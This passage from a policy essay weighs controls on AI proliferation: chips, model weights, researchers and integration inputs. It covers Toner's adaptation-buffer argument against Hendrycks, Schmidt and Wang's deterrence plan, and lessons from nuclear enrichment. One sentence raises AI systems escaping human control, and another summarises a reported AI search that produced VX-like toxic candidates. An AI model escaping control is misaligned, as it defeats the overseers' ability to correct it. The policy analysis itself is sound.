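Another sign is that restricted customers get access through another company. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military. The US government lets developers make most decisions about customers, so they have to weigh national security against sales.

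### Policy on researchers and secrets

If know-how is the limit, a government should help its companies keep their methods secret and their researchers in the country. It might also restrict research. These measures would stop a state that has bought a data centre but can't assemble an experienced team from developing frontier AI.

Barnett considers how governments could enforce limits on research. They could track the people capable of advancing the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. Such people are still relatively few, so other governments might notice if a secret programme recruited many of them. The system would fail if researchers moved to states that refused to cooperate, or if governments kept inspectors out of classified programmes. Tracking researchers would matter much less once AI could do the research.

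Secrecy has a similar weakness, since it delays a rival only until someone rediscovers the method, as DeepSeek did within months of OpenAI's o1. A government can track this by recording how long rivals take to match unpublished methods. It should also watch for well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing, though some will just have joined a company that doesn't publish. Restrictions on foreign researchers can backfire by driving some of them abroad with their know-how.

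### The inputs that turn a model into harm

If integration is the limit, controlling models matters less than controlling the other inputs a state needs, which vary by the kind of harm. Sytsma recommends using the time gained from other controls to work on these inputs, because they may remain scarce after the models have become common.

The inputs needed for biological weapons include laboratory materials, and companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they are ordering. A cyber attack requires a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed, so fixing flaws faster takes away something attackers need.

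Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours, they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the program predicted to be more toxic. No control on frontier training would have prevented this, but a state would still need the ingredients, equipment and chemists to make any of these molecules.

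Monitoring users is not enough, because outsiders cannot observe a model that runs on local hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* therefore concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer sufficient.

Conventional forces are a different problem, because outsiders can't stop an army from retraining its officers. They can restrict sensors and weapons parts, but many of these have civilian uses. Military advantage is relative, so a government may gain more by improving how its own forces use AI than by restricting an opponent's supplies. One sign that an opponent is overcoming the limit would be exercises in which junior officers act on a model's warnings without waiting for headquarters.

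### What a wrong diagnosis costs

| Limit | Instrument | Whom it mainly stops | How it fails | Sign of failure | Cost if another limit matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Controls on chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute | States that want to train large models or run them on a large scale | Smuggling, foreign production, more efficient methods | The compute gap shrinks, or small clusters produce strong models | Lost sales and strained alliances, while harmful small or downloaded models spread |
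| Weights | Security standards, release rules, limits on access | States that can't train a similar model | One theft or one release | A copy appears abroad, or an open model matches a restricted one | Customers lose a service that others can replace |
| Talent | Secrecy, retention of staff, limits on research | States without an experienced team | Researchers move, rivals rediscover methods, AI does the research | Rivals quickly match unpublished methods | Foreign researchers leave, and science slows |
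| Integration | Screening of laboratory orders, faster software repair, controls on weapons parts | Large armed forces and complex weapons programmes | Small teams need little integration, and armies learn quickly in war | Exercises show new ways of working, or novices succeed in laboratory trials | Dangerous models spread while governments trust organizational barriers |

Several writers think governments already rely too much on limits on computing power. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that most policy assumes dangerous models will need huge computing resources, so it may fail as small open models become more capable and easier to train undetected. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a military version of this argument. Armed forces increasingly want to use cheap drones with fairly simple models to destroy tanks, air defence systems or aircraft carriers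 that cost far more. A rule that measures danger by training compute misses these systems. The paper proposes judging an AI system by its effect instead, such as whether it lets one side destroy the other's equipment at a fraction of the replacement cost.

This is a good argument against relying only on compute, but it doesn't show that chip controls are useless. The drones of 2026 are a different threat from a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws, and such a model still appears first in data centres that governments can locate.

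The errors also differ in how easily a government can correct them. Among possible losses of control, Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips difficult to reverse. A government unsure what limits the spread of capabilities therefore has some reason to prioritise weights and new chips, even if it suspects that integration is the main obstacle today. But this reasoning can justify almost any restriction unless the government first specifies which capability it fears and how it would recognise it.

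### Deny, adapt or negotiate

The clearest dispute over strategy is between Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and three advocates of nonproliferation: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) describes their plan as tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building in safeguards. She stresses that these measures are meant to keep AI from malicious actors such as terrorists.

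Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence between rival great powers. States would threaten to sabotage an AI project that might give its owner a decisive advantage, for example by degrading a training run or damaging a data centre. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Such deterrence works best if compute is the limit, because a saboteur needs a large target and nobody can credibly threaten every pair of servers that might hold a copied model.

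Toner agrees that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks but rejects indefinite nonproliferation. She distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and those aimed at a fixed level of capability. Training a frontier model takes more compute every year, so governments can find the few places that do it. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, becomes cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in soil were enough and the authorities had to watch anyone with enough land. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

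She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer, and she would use it to prepare. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, use the best models in defensive software, screen DNA orders, and stockpile protective equipment. Forecasting a capability earlier or delaying open release can lengthen the buffer, so she does support limited nonproliferation.

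Toner's strategy is the most consistent with the evidence on falling costs. Its weakness is that the buffer is short. Epoch AI estimates that defenders have six or seven months before an open model catches up in cyber attack, and hospitals rarely replace old computer systems that fast. Vaccines and disease monitoring take years. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Her argument also covers only misuse, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

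Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep misusable models from spreading at all, and Toner wants to slow their spread while defences improve. They disagree less than the title of Toner's essay suggests, because for the first year or so both would tighten security around model weights and delay some releases. After that, Toner would let the restrictions weaken, while Hendrycks and his co-authors would have to extend them to ever smaller computers.

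A third group thinks that denying states AI technology makes them build their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Many smaller states have started national models partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. But most of these models are far from the frontier, so wanting to build one doesn't guarantee success. The argument is strongest for China, which has the industry to build its own technology and seems to have chosen to do so already.

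Others would restrain everyone, including the leaders. Barnett wants governments to preserve the option of an international limit on the size of training runs, with inspections. He thinks it is easier to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one, because training takes tens of thousands of chips and running takes a few. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He suggests that Washington threaten to throttle China's development to get a mutual deal. Chip controls could then be a bargaining tool, and their success would depend on what Beijing offered in return for lifting them. Beijing's willingness to do without H200s suggests that Washington might have to concede a lot to get a deal.

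### Lessons from nuclear supply controls

Supporters of denial can point to nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog credit a robust nonproliferation regime with limiting the weapons' spread to nine states. But Jenkins points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether the regime should mainly restrict technology or change what states want.

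Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that restricting technology no longer works. He examined 20 countries' histories with the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of the countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. MIT News adds his finding that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past programmes. Engineers developed the basic centrifuge design in the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly every state could now build it without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

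*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's article on how much smaller the task of enriching uranium had become. Early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. With centrifuges, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

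This weakens Toner's contrast between nuclear technology and AI. A bomb still needs about as much uranium as before, but enriching it became far cheaper, so nuclear controls have already faced a version of her problem. AI could reach the same point within a few years. If a dangerous capability needed a computing cluster like the leading one of 2026, at $5.7 billion, and its cost halved every 8 months, it would cost as little as Kemp's plant after:

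log₂($5.7 billion ÷ $20 million) × 8 ≈ 65 months, or about five and a half years

Kemp's evidence is about enrichment, and a state that can enrich uranium must still build a weapon. Iraq's failures show how much can go wrong along the way. Controls that couldn't prevent a programme may have delayed it, and a delay of several years allows time for a new government or alliance to end the programme. But if most states could enrich uranium and only nine have nuclear weapons, most of the others probably don't want them enough. Kemp concludes that policy should focus again on states' motives, and Allison and Herzog similarly recommend working on incentives as technology makes the bomb easier to build.

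Changing governments' motives for seeking AI will be harder than changing their motives for seeking nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons are valuable mainly to armed forces, whereas AI could also bring economic growth and has no close substitute. Treaties and guarantees will therefore not persuade governments to do without it.

States may be easier to persuade on narrower questions. A state may want AI for its hospitals and still see no benefit in an uncontrolled epidemic, so it would give up less by agreeing not to use AI for particular purposes than by accepting a ban on models. A state that can count on an ally's models also has less reason to train its own, much as Japan and Germany rely on American protection instead of building nuclear weapons. The ally's promise of access would have to be much more dependable than American access was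 in June 2026, when an order from Washington took two models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).
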